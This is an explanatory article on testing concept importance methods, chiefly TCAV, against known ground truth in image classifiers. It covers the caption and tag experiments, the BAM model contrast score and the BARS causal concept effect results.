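# Testing concept importance methods against known ground truth

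## What concept importance methods measure, and what can count as ground truth

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and produces a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a picture received a given score. Concept importance methods try to measure how much a model's score depends on a concept, for instance how much its "zebra" score depends on stripes. A concept here is any property that a person can name and illustrate with examples, such as a texture, a colour or a kind of object. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

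Saliency maps, which predate TCAV, give a weight to every pixel of one picture. A map may highlight a zebra's flank, but the viewer still has to guess whether its stripes, outline or colour made the difference. TCAV gives one number for a whole class and attaches it to a named property. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested whether that number is right mostly by building models whose dependence on a concept they could establish in some other way.

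### From activations to a concept activation vector

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and outputs a new list, called its activations. If layer $l$ outputs $m$ numbers, its activations for a picture are a point in $m$-dimensional space. We can split the network into two parts after layer $l$. The lower part, $f_l$, turns a picture $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$. The upper part, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the logit for class $k$, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

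People usually can't interpret a single activation. TCAV relies on the assumption that they can interpret a direction in activation space, because pictures with stripes lie, as a group, to one side of pictures without them. An analyst finds the direction for "striped" as follows.

1. Collect a concept set, for example photographs of striped objects. These need not come from the training data, and "striped" need not be one of the model's classes. For some concepts Kim and colleagues made do with 30 pictures from a search engine.
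2. Collect a random set, which is simply a batch of arbitrary photographs.
3. Run both sets through $f_l$ and record the activations.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. This means finding a vector $v$ and a number $b$ such that $v \cdot a + b$ comes out positive for activations $a$ from the concept set and negative for activations from the random set.

The points where $v \cdot a + b = 0$ form a flat boundary between the groups. The vector $v$ is normal (at right angles) to that boundary and points to the concept side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$. The groups usually overlap somewhat, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent.

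The vector only separates one set of pictures from another, and the analyst supplies the label "striped". If many of the striped objects are also red, the vector may point partly towards red, a problem that Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. The vector also depends on the comparison set. If the analyst replaces the random photographs with pictures of dots and meshes, the vector captures the narrower difference between stripes and those textures. Even with purely random photographs, each fresh draw gives a somewhat different vector, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) stress in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

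### From the vector to a score

Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is a list of $m$ numbers, each giving the rate at which the score changes with one activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy layer with only two activations, a gradient of $(3, -1)$ and a CAV of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give a sensitivity of $1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$. This is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise this picture's zebra score.

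That is a fact about one picture. To say something about a class, Kim and colleagues take all inputs $X_k$ with the label $k$ and count how many have a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } X_k \text{ with positive } S_{C,k,l}(x)}{\text{number of all inputs in } X_k}$$

Suppose five zebra pictures have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.05 and 1.2. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8.

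The count ignores the sizes of the sensitivities. If the −0.1 were −10, the TCAV score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would fall from 0.45 to −1.53. If the 0.05 were −0.05, a difference that may be pure noise, the score would drop to 0.6. Scores near 1 are usually read as a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 as a neutral one and scores near 0 as a mostly negative one. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) repeats this reading but warns that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. A model whose zebra score does not respond to the direction at all would therefore get a TCAV score of 0, which looks like a strong negative influence, while five sensitivities of 0.0001 would give a score of 1.0. A TCAV score measures how consistently the sensitivity has the same sign across a class, not how much the model relies on the concept. *α-TCAV*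 proposes a smooth count in which sensitivities near zero contribute about one half, but most of the founding experiments used the original count.

A linear classifier produces a vector even for a meaningless concept set, so Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random batch each time. They run a two-sided t-test on the TCAV scores, with a Bonferroni correction (a stricter threshold to allow for several tests), and keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

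This guards against scores that vary from run to run, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's example of an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. It protects much less against a vector that picks up the wrong property every time, because its scores can be very stable.

### Encoded or used, plausible or faithful

High accuracy of the linear classifier is evidence that the layer encodes the concept, meaning that someone can read the concept from the activations. The sensitivities are supposed to show something different, that the model uses the concept, meaning that changing the concept changes the output.

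A model can encode a concept without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a model that learns to judge whether one sentence follows from another, trained only on sentences whose main verb is in the past tense. Tense cannot help with this task because it never varies, yet a separate classifier can recover tense from the model's internal representation of new sentences. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) traces the general problem to training such classifiers independently of the model. A correlation they detect between activations and a concept may play no part in the model's computation.

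TCAV does more than read the activations, because its gradient runs through the model's upper layers. If those layers ignored the direction of the CAV completely, the sensitivity would be zero. But the direction may not represent the concept alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a bicycle classifier whose training pictures often show bicycles and cars together. The classifier has seen enough variety that it does not rely on cars, so editing them out of the pictures would hardly change its bicycle score. But a "car" vector in this model could easily point partly towards bicycles, or towards the streets where both appear, and then a step along it would raise the bicycle score. The analyst would report cars as important to a model that does not use them. Most of the later experiments test for this kind of false positive.

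A derivative describes the effect of a very small change to a picture's activations, while adding or removing stripes is a large change. If the function is strongly curved, the derivative may not predict the effect of the large change. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, therefore take a step of finite length along the vector and compare the model's outputs before and after it.

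Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to describe how the model reached it. They suggest that a persuasive but wrong explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

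The zebra result, the standard illustration of TCAV, cannot validate the method because nobody has an independent record of which features the networks used. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" mattered for the zebra class in two widely used networks, and they wrote that results like this one "confirmed our commonsense intuition". But that intuition is about zebras, or about how people recognise them. A network might classify zebras by the shape of the head, a roughly equal mix of black and white, or dry grass in the background. A method that simply returned whatever people associate with the class name would have produced the same result and would deserve no trust. Surprising results are just as hard to use as evidence, because a high score for a strange concept could reflect a discovery about the model or a fault in the method, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

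Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided labels, because a label specifies the right answer but not how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies. Wenkmann and Garreau compared several ways of computing CAVs but left open which one works best in use, citing the lack of ground truth.

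### Three kinds of ground truth

Experimenters can establish part of the ground truth by controlling the data. They add a caption, an object or a texture to the training pictures (a planted concept) and decide how often it appears with each label. But this doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. A network trained on pictures whose captions perfectly predict the label might still classify by the picture, without using the caption. So experimenters also need to measure the model's behaviour independently of the method being tested. Randomization tests, which scramble the weights or labels and check that the explanation changes, don't need this measurement, but they can only detect methods whose explanations fail to change.

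The simplest measurement is the network's accuracy after the concept is removed. Kim and colleagues used this in their caption experiment, training networks on captioned pictures and then testing them on pictures without captions. If accuracy barely drops, the network can do the task without the caption, while a large drop means it needed the caption or something removed with it.

Kim and colleagues are right to call this an "approximated ground truth", because accuracy can understate or overstate a concept's importance. If the picture and the caption are each enough alone, accuracy stays perfect without captions, even if the caption raised the score whenever it was present. Accuracy also changes only when a decision flips. If removing the concept lowers the model's probability for the correct class from 0.95 to 0.70 on every picture, the model has clearly responded to the concept, but its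 accuracy has not changed. Accuracy can overstate importance for a different reason. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out that a picture with something cut out of it may resemble nothing in the training data, so that accuracy falls because the input is unusual. Retraining on the altered pictures would fix this, but it would produce a different model from the one under study.

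An experimenter can reasonably expect accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture content to rise and fall together across a series of models. But one cannot be converted into the other, so an accuracy of 90 per cent does not imply that the TCAV score should be 0.9.

Yang and Kim take this limitation as their starting point. Since nobody knows how important a feature is to a model in absolute terms, they control how important it is to one model relative to another. They paste objects into photographs of scenes and train two classifiers on the same pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. The object should matter more to the object classifier. If $G_c(f, X)$ is the importance, between 0 and 1, that a method assigns to concept $c$ in model $f$ over correctly classified inputs $X$, the model contrast score is

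$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1, X) - G_c(f_2, X)$$

where $f_1$ is the model that needs the concept more. For TCAV, $G_c$ is the TCAV score itself. A method that gives the object 0.9 in the object classifier and 0.3 in the scene classifier has a contrast of 0.6. A method that gives 0.9 in both has a contrast of zero, however sensible its first answer looked.

The test uses a subtraction because a broken method that returns 0 for everything would do well if the test only required low importance for the object in the scene classifier. Raw values are also hard to compare between methods, since two working methods may use their scales differently.

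The comparison only establishes which of two models should rely more on a concept. In the example, 0.3 might be a false positive, or the scene classifier might really use the objects a little. The comparison also doesn't establish how large the contrast should be, so if one method gives 0.6 and another gives 0.4, both have the order right and neither is shown to be more faithful. The order itself has to be checked too. Yang and Kim do this by removing the objects or the scenes and measuring accuracy, so the doubts about removal also apply here to some extent, but a rough check is enough when two models differ as much as these do.

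The most informative measurement is the change in output when only the concept changes. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $C_0$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

Here $I$ is an image, $g$ is the process that generates images, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The notation $do(C_0 = 1)$ means that someone has added the concept to an image and changed nothing else, rather than selecting images that already contain it. Experimenters make counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one image that differ only in the concept, then run the model on both and average the differences. If three pairs give zebra probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and 0.7 and 0.5, the differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the effect is their average, 0.2. Pfau and colleagues apply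 the same idea to single images, so that a method can be checked on each one.

This gives the direction and size of the effect in the units of the model's output. It also separates the effect of cars from that of bicycles, because editing out a car leaves the bicycle in place, no matter how often the two appeared together in training.

Measuring a concept's effect this way assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. Even where the assumption holds, the edit can be very hard to make. For example, measuring the effect of "male" on a doctor classifier would require replacing every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Exact pairs therefore come mostly from artificial images or simple alterations. For natural photographs, experimenters use generative models, whose edits may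 also change other things. The result also depends on $g$. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a photograph is a different intervention from putting a real car in the scene, and a model may respond to them differently.

Averaging can also hide a concept's effect. If stripes raise the score by 0.3 in half the pictures and lower it by 0.3 in the other half, the average effect is zero even though the model uses stripes every time. A gap between the average effect and a TCAV score also doesn't necessarily mean the TCAV score is wrong, because the average effect measures the response to a whole edit, while TCAV uses only the sign of the response to a tiny step.

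All three measurements also concern the network's output, whereas a CAV is specific to one layer. If TCAV gives a concept a score of 0.9 at one layer and 0.4 at another, we can't tell from an effect of 0.2 on the output which score is right, or whether both are.

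## Models trained on planted captions and pasted objects

The first test of TCAV against ground truth appeared in the 2018 paper by Kim and colleagues that introduced the method. It used a very simple planted concept, a word written on a photograph. Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. They presented it in *BIM*, the first version of the paper that introduced the model contrast score.

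### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues chose three arbitrary classes, zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and wrote a caption at the bottom of each photograph. A noise parameter $p$ set how often the caption was wrong. At $p = 0$, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". At $p = 0.3$, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", in place of the right one. At $p = 1$ every caption was a random word, so captions could not help with the task. (One sentence in the paper describes $p$ as the probability that caption and class agree, but the paper's own examples only make sense if $p$ is the probability of a replacement.)

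Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different value of $p$. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they ran each network on pictures without captions and recorded its accuracy for each class. They took high accuracy as a sign that the network used the picture.

To apply TCAV, Kim and colleagues needed one vector for the picture content and another for the caption. They derived the image CAV for each class from that class's photographs. For the caption CAV, they kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, which left a legible word on a background of coloured noise. They then computed the TCAV scores of both concepts in each network.

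For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept were both high in all four networks. Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks used the picture more than the caption at every noise level, and that TCAV had correctly detected this. For cucumbers, both measures rose as the captions became less reliable.

The cucumber result is more informative than the cab result, because a method that always returned a high score would have matched the cab result too. A high score for cabs was also close to guaranteed, because the image CAV for cabs is a direction that separates photographs of cabs from other pictures. In any network that can recognise a cab by sight, a step in that direction should raise its score for the cab class.

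That leaves four cucumber networks as the real test. Kim and colleagues judged the agreement from a plot and gave no correlation or other measure of fit. Four networks can be ordered in 24 ways, so a score unrelated to accuracy would still rise at every step about once in 24 tries. This is decent evidence for a first experiment, but with only one network per noise level, it doesn't show how much the score and the accuracy vary between training runs. The paper also reports TCAV results for only two of its three classes.

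The examples for the caption CAV are words on noise, so the vector may point partly towards noise unless the pictures used as the linear classifier's negative examples are also shuffled.

### Why accuracy without captions is a weak check

Suppose a network adds 2 to the cab score when the picture shows a cab and 10 when the caption reads "cab". It scores zebra and cucumber the same way and picks the class with the highest score. A cab with the correct caption scores 12. Without the caption, the cab score falls to 2, but zebra and cucumber still score 0, so the network is right every time. By Kim and colleagues' reasoning, this network relies on the picture, even though the caption adds five times as much to the score. If the same cab is captioned "cucumber", the network labels it a cucumber, by 10 to 2.

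High accuracy without captions therefore shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, not that it ignored the caption when there was one. This distinction hardly matters at $p = 1$, because random words can't help the network and training doesn't reward responding to them. But it matters a great deal at $p = 0$, where the picture and caption agree on every training example, so training doesn't favor using one over the other.

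Low accuracy is better evidence than high accuracy. A network that fails on cucumbers once the captions are removed must have depended on the captions, or at least been disrupted by their absence. This is another reason to give the cucumber series more weight than the cab result.

Kim and colleagues could have run a second check with the caption examples they already had for the CAV. Every pixel outside the caption is shuffled in these pictures, so they contain almost nothing but the caption. A network that classifies them correctly can use the caption, regardless of its accuracy on pictures without captions. The network in the example above would have scored 100 per cent on both this test and the one without captions, so nobody would have concluded that it relied on the picture alone.

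### Fifty people reading saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also asked whether saliency maps could have conveyed the same information. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The study used the networks with 0 and 100 per cent noise and two kinds of map. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

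Each worker saw maps from only one of the networks and did six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and map type. Each task showed four pictures with their maps. The worker then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model on a ten-point scale, and gave their confidence on a five-point scale.

Workers using the maps correctly identified the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and the sampling error for 300 answers is about three percentage points, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one. Whenever one type of map led workers to the right answer, the other type did not. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident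 when they were wrong as when they were right. This is arguably worse than the low accuracy, because users of these maps get no warning of their mistakes.

The study's ground truth comes from accuracy without captions, so it has the weaknesses described above. For cabs at 0 per cent noise, the workers rated the caption as more important, which Kim and colleagues count as a mistake. But caption and picture always agreed in this network's training data, so it may well have relied more on the caption. In that case, the workers and the maps were right and the ground truth was wrong. The result at 100 per cent noise is harder to explain this way, because the captions were random and the workers still saw no clear difference between caption and picture.

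The comparison with TCAV is also uneven. The workers had to turn a set of pictures into a rating, while Kim and colleagues read the TCAV scores off a plot themselves, knowing what to look for. The study is good evidence that people struggle to get this kind of answer from saliency maps, but it didn't measure how well they would do with TCAV, because no worker saw a TCAV score.

### Tags that contradict the picture

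De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, repeated the experiment with a better check. They kept the three classes but replaced the captions with tags, which were letters in coloured squares of random size and position. Zebras got a purple "Z", taxis a magenta "T" and cucumbers a cyan "C". They trained five networks, with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the training pictures.

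The test pictures all carried the wrong tag. Taxis had the "Z", cucumbers the "T" and zebras the "C", with 200 pictures per class. Because the picture and the tag indicate different classes, the network's answer shows which one influences it more. The network in the earlier example, with 2 for the picture and 10 for the caption, would get every test picture wrong.

Accuracy fell for every class as the share of tagged training pictures rose, but much faster for some classes than for others. It fell fast for cucumbers, and the networks classified most of the cucumber pictures as taxis, based on the "T". Accuracy for taxis stayed high in every network except the one trained only on tagged pictures.

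That last network had learned to call any picture without a "C" or a "T" a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". The "Z" was unnecessary because two tags are enough to separate three classes. On pictures without any tags, this network would get every zebra right and every taxi and cucumber wrong. Anyone who applied the check from the caption experiment only to zebras would conclude that the network recognised them by sight. The published cab result doesn't rule out a similar explanation, in which "cab" was partly the default answer for pictures without a caption.

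De Santis and colleagues then computed TCAV scores. In the network trained without tags, the scores were correctly high for the animals and objects and neutral or negative for the tags. In the networks trained with tags, TCAV gave high scores to both the pictured concepts and the tags, even as the accuracies showed reliance shifting from the picture to the tag. They attribute this to TCAV counting only the signs of the sensitivities, so "taxi" and "T" can both score near 1 even if one has ten times the effect of the other.

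For a network that uses both picture and tag, two high scores are reasonable given what TCAV measures. But they don't show which concept matters more, and the caption experiment presented TCAV as a way to find that out. High scores for the picture content are harder to justify in the fully tagged network, which had trouble recognising the objects.

De Santis and colleagues propose an alternative, Visual-TCAV, which keeps the sizes. It uses integrated gradients to divide the class score among the activations of a layer, starting from a layer of zeros. It then gives more weight to the activations that line up with the CAV and to the places in the picture where the concept appears. Its values followed the accuracies much better. In the fully tagged network, for example, it gave nearly zero to both the "Z" tag and the taxi. De Santis and colleagues were testing their own method, on five small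 networks, and again judged agreement mostly by eye, so their evidence is about as strong as Kim and colleagues' original evidence for TCAV. The result also doesn't show that the original plot was wrong, because this was a new experiment rather than a rerun, and coloured tags at random places may be easier for a network to pick up than words in a fixed position.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim avoid the redundancy problem differently, by making the planted concept useless for the task. They cut objects from ten classes out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with outlines drawn around the objects, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene from a collection called MiniPlaces. Each object fills between a third and a half of the scene and is placed at random. The benchmark, which they later renamed BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), has 100,000 pictures. They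 are split into 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, according to PyPI's *BAM*, its page on the public index of Python software.

The object classifier and the scene classifier both started from a ResNet50 already trained to classify ordinary photographs. All the objects appear equally often in all the scenes, so a dog is as likely to appear in a bedroom as in a bamboo forest. Knowing the object therefore doesn't help predict the scene, or vice versa.

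Yang and Kim checked this by removing first the part of the image that should not matter, then the part that should. They removed a scene by filling the background with grey, and an object by using the original photograph of the scene.

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene together | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Without the part that should not matter | 93.1% | 93.6% |
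| With only the part that should not matter | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy. The last row reports a test that the caption experiment lacked. If the scene classifier had used objects as a back-up for the scenery, it should have scored above chance on objects against a grey background, but it did not.

They also compared the outputs with and without the irrelevant part, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When both predictions were correct, the median was below $10^{-7}$, practically zero. This number looks better than it should because it excludes the pictures in which removing the part changed the prediction. For those pictures, the medians were 2.2 for the object classifier and 1.0 for the scene classifier. They were rare, however, as about 98 per cent of correct predictions stayed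 correct.

These results establish that objects matter far more to one classifier than to the other, which is enough for the model contrast score. They don't prove that the scene classifier ignores objects entirely, because a classifier that labelled every grey picture a bedroom would also score about 10 per cent, and an object can shift the scores a little without changing the predicted label.

### The model contrast score at work

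The model contrast score needs one importance value per concept and model, and for TCAV this is the TCAV score. A saliency map has a weight for every pixel, so Yang and Kim first average the weights over the object:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights that the map gives to the object's $n$ pixels. $\bar{w}$ is then averaged over all correctly classified pictures.

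Suppose a dog covers four pixels. In the object classifier, the map gives these pixels 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. In the scene classifier, it gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. The contrast is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For TCAV, suppose a step towards "dog" raises the relevant class score for 90 of 100 pictures in the object classifier and 35 of 100 in the scene classifier. TCAV's contrast is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

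The two numbers are on different scales, so TCAV's apparent win does not show that it is the better method. Halving all the saliency method's weights would reduce its contrast to 0.15 without changing how the maps look or the ranking of their pixels.

Yang and Kim compared TCAV with six saliency methods. TCAV and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer, both had high contrasts, though later researchers have interpreted TCAV's results on this benchmark less favourably. Most of the other methods changed in the right direction but by less. Guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges, hardly changed in their examples, and the dog's outline stayed visible throughout.

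For TCAV they tested only the concept "dog". They made its CAV from 100 pictures with a pasted dog and 100 scenes with nothing pasted in, computed TCAV scores at several layers, and averaged over the layers that passed a significance test. Because only the dog pictures had a pasted object, the CAV may partly represent "something pasted" rather than "dog". Scenes with other pasted objects would have been a better comparison.

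The baseline is also odd. When Yang and Kim replaced the dog CAV with random vectors, TCAV's contrast was −0.3, but one would expect a value near zero because random directions mean nothing in either network. If random vectors can produce a contrast that large, a contrast of 0.2 or 0.3 for a real concept would be weak evidence. With the real dog CAV, TCAV's contrast was positive and among the highest, so this doesn't overturn the result, but the baseline deserved an explanation.

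Yang and Kim's first title included the phrase "ground truth", but the later one uses "relative feature importance" instead, which is more accurate. The comparison table in *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for feature attribution methods, lists BAM as having no ground truth, presumably because nobody knows how much importance the dog should get in any one model.

### Ten networks and one dog

Comparing two extreme models is a coarse test, so Yang and Kim also trained a series of ten scene classifiers, varying only the share $k$ of scene classes that contained a dog. At $k = 0.1$, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was enough to identify the class. At $k = 0.5$, a dog narrowed the scene down to five classes. At $k = 1$, dogs appeared in every class and gave no information. A method should therefore assign the dog more importance for the "bamboo forest" prediction when $k$ is lower.

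To check this, they removed the dogs from the bamboo forests. With $k = 0.1$, accuracy for that class fell from 97 to 78 per cent. They then used each method to contrast each network with the $k = 1$ network, and correlated these contrasts with the accuracy drops across the series. TCAV had the highest Pearson correlation of the seven methods, closely followed by Grad-CAM.

Unlike the raw contrast, a correlation doesn't depend on a method's scale, so this ranking is fairer, and it is TCAV's best result in the benchmark. But it tests less than Yang and Kim intended. They expected the dog's importance to decline gradually as $k$ rose, but the accuracy drop is between 14 and 21 percentage points for every network up to $k = 0.6$ and roughly zero from $k = 0.7$ onwards. The ten networks therefore form two groups, and a method that gave the same high value to the first group and the same low value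 to the second would correlate almost perfectly with the accuracy drop. TCAV's high correlation shows mainly that it can tell networks that need the dog from networks that don't. It is little evidence that TCAV can track finer differences, which De Santis and colleagues found it did poorly.

Redundancy matters here too. At $k = 0.1$ the dog was a perfect sign of a bamboo forest, yet the network still recognised 78 per cent of the forests without it. The scores for some of those forests may have dropped a lot without changing the accuracy, so the flat stretch up to $k = 0.6$ could be real or a limit of accuracy as a measure.

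TCAV did less well in a later, more demanding test of a similar kind. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) examined classifiers for melanoma, a skin cancer. It used positive controls, which are classifiers with a known target concept that a working method should find. To pass a control, in at least six of eight settings TCAV had to give the target the highest average score of all the concepts, and that score had to differ significantly from the scores of random vectors. The study fixed this rule before the run. TCAV passed on 11 of the 16 matched controls.

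A much simpler method that doesn't use the network's internals did better. It fits a regression that predicts the classifier's logit from another model's outputs and the picture's average colour, and the target concept had the largest coefficient in all 16 controls. The study set no pass rule for the regression in advance, so this result isn't strictly comparable with TCAV's. Still, TCAV failed in nearly a third of the cases with a known answer, under a rule that required the right concept to rank first. BAM did not test this ranking, because it tested TCAV on one concept and compared the scores across networks.

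The melanoma study also calls another of its passing results circular, because TCAV's concept examples and the control's training labels came from the same automatically generated labels. If those labels partly tracked something else, the CAV and the classifier would have the same error and still match. A similar objection applies to the image CAVs in the caption experiment, because they came from photographs with the label the network had learned to predict.

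### The metrics that leave TCAV out

Yang and Kim could not apply BAM's other two metrics to TCAV because both metrics test for false positives in single images, while TCAV gives one score for a whole class.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. It compares the weight given to the same region of a picture with and without a pasted object. The region should get less weight when the object is there, because the object is useless to this classifier and the scenery it covers is useful. The rate is the share of pictures in which the weight is lower with the object, and a random mask gives 50 per cent. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best.

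The input independence rate relies on a patch that looks like a dog but barely affects the network. Yang and Kim start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels to minimise

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 - \eta_1 \|\delta\|^2 + \mathcal{R}$$

where $\delta$ is the patch. The first term keeps the network's output close to what it was without the patch. The second, with its weight $\eta_1$, rewards a large patch, because otherwise the best solution would be no patch at all. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, keeps the pixel values in the valid range and discourages changes outside the dog region. In one of their examples the squared change in the output is only 0.2 while the dog is plainly visible. An explanation of the network should hardly react to such a patch, so the metric counts the pictures in which the weight on the region changes by less than 10 per cent. Apart from Grad-CAM and the plain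 gradient, most methods failed on more than 80 per cent of the pictures.

The plain gradient did well on both of these metrics and badly on the model contrast score. A method's rank on one metric is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the others, and we can't infer from TCAV's first place in the correlation test how it would have done on these two. Conceptual sensitivity can be computed for each picture, so one could insert the patch and see whether the sensitivity to "dog" changes. That would have measured TCAV's false positive rate within one model, which Yang and Kim's comparison between models cannot do.

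## Models that encode a concept but do not use it

To measure false positives within one model, experimenters need a network that encodes a concept and good evidence that the network doesn't use it. They can get both with BARS, a set of very simple images in which they can change a concept exactly.

### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues used BARS to show why they wanted a causal measure. Each image shows a single bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green, and the network has to name the orientation. Colour is irrelevant to this task, but a network can use it as a hint if most horizontal bars are red and most vertical bars are green. We therefore can't tell from the task alone whether a network uses colour.

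Goyal and colleagues computed the causal concept effect of colour, which is the average change in the model's output when only the colour changes. A program draws the BARS images, so they could redraw every test image with the bar in the other colour without changing its position or width. They call the result the ground-truth causal concept effect because these counterfactual pairs are exact.

They trained a small network on each of several versions of BARS that differed in how closely colour followed orientation. The plain difference in the table is the average output for bars of one colour minus the average for the other, with no bars redrawn.

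| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain difference mostly reflects the data. In the 60/40 version, a network that ignored colour and classified every bar correctly would still have a plain difference of 0.2, because 60 per cent of the red bars and 40 per cent of the green ones are horizontal. Goyal and colleagues think TCAV has the same fault, since it gives colour a score of 0.76 where the true effect is 0.00, and 1.00 where the true effect is 0.58.

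I would separate these two cases because TCAV scores and true effects are on different scales. A TCAV score is the share of signs that are positive, not the size of the effect, so a score of 1.00 isn't a mistake when the true effect is 0.58. The score of 0.76 is a mistake, but its error should be measured from the neutral value of 0.5 rather than from zero.

The TCAV scores in the table are also in nearly the right order. The same holds for a test in which Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. Across four networks, the true effect of the object rose from 0.13 to 0.69, and the TCAV score rose with it from 0.72 to 1.00. (They had to pick two scenes that look alike. When the scenes were easy to tell apart, networks ignored the object even though it predicted the label.)

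TCAV's score is harder to defend in another of their examples. They made 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical bars red, and trained the network on plenty of data. It learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction for a bar in either colour, so the true effect of colour was zero. The TCAV score was 1.0, the same as for a network in which colour had an effect of 0.58, so no rescaling could make the scores match the true effects.

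Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class misled TCAV. This might happen, for example, in a layer with two activations, where the first is 1 for horizontal bars and −1 for vertical ones, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for green. In the 90/10 data, the first activation averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for red bars and −0.8 for green bars. If an analyst represents "red" by the vector from the green average to the red average, that vector is (1.6, 2), which points almost as much towards "horizontal" as towards "red". A step along it raises the "horizontal" score even if the network uses only the first activation. In the 60/40 data the vector is (0.4, 2), so the same step raises the score less, but TCAV counts only whether the score rises, not by how much. A trained linear classifier may give a vector that points less towards "horizontal", and the problem doesn't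 arise if the colour examples come from balanced data.

When Goyal and colleagues did balance the colours, they reported that the true effect and the TCAV score were both zero, and they counted this as a success for TCAV. But a neutral concept should score 0.5. A score of zero would normally mean that the sensitivity to colour was never positive. Perhaps they entered a zero whenever the score failed the significance test, but they don't explain the zero.

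The paper's alternative estimates the causal concept effect when the images can't be redrawn. It uses a variational autoencoder, a type of generative network, to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. When the autoencoder generated both images in each pair, the estimates were close to the truth, at 0.02 for a true effect of 0.00 and 0.59 for a true effect of 0.58. When it started from a real image and generated only the counterpart, it avoided the false positive, with an estimate of 0.00, but it underestimated the real effects, giving 0.30 for 0.58 and 0.04 for 0.39.

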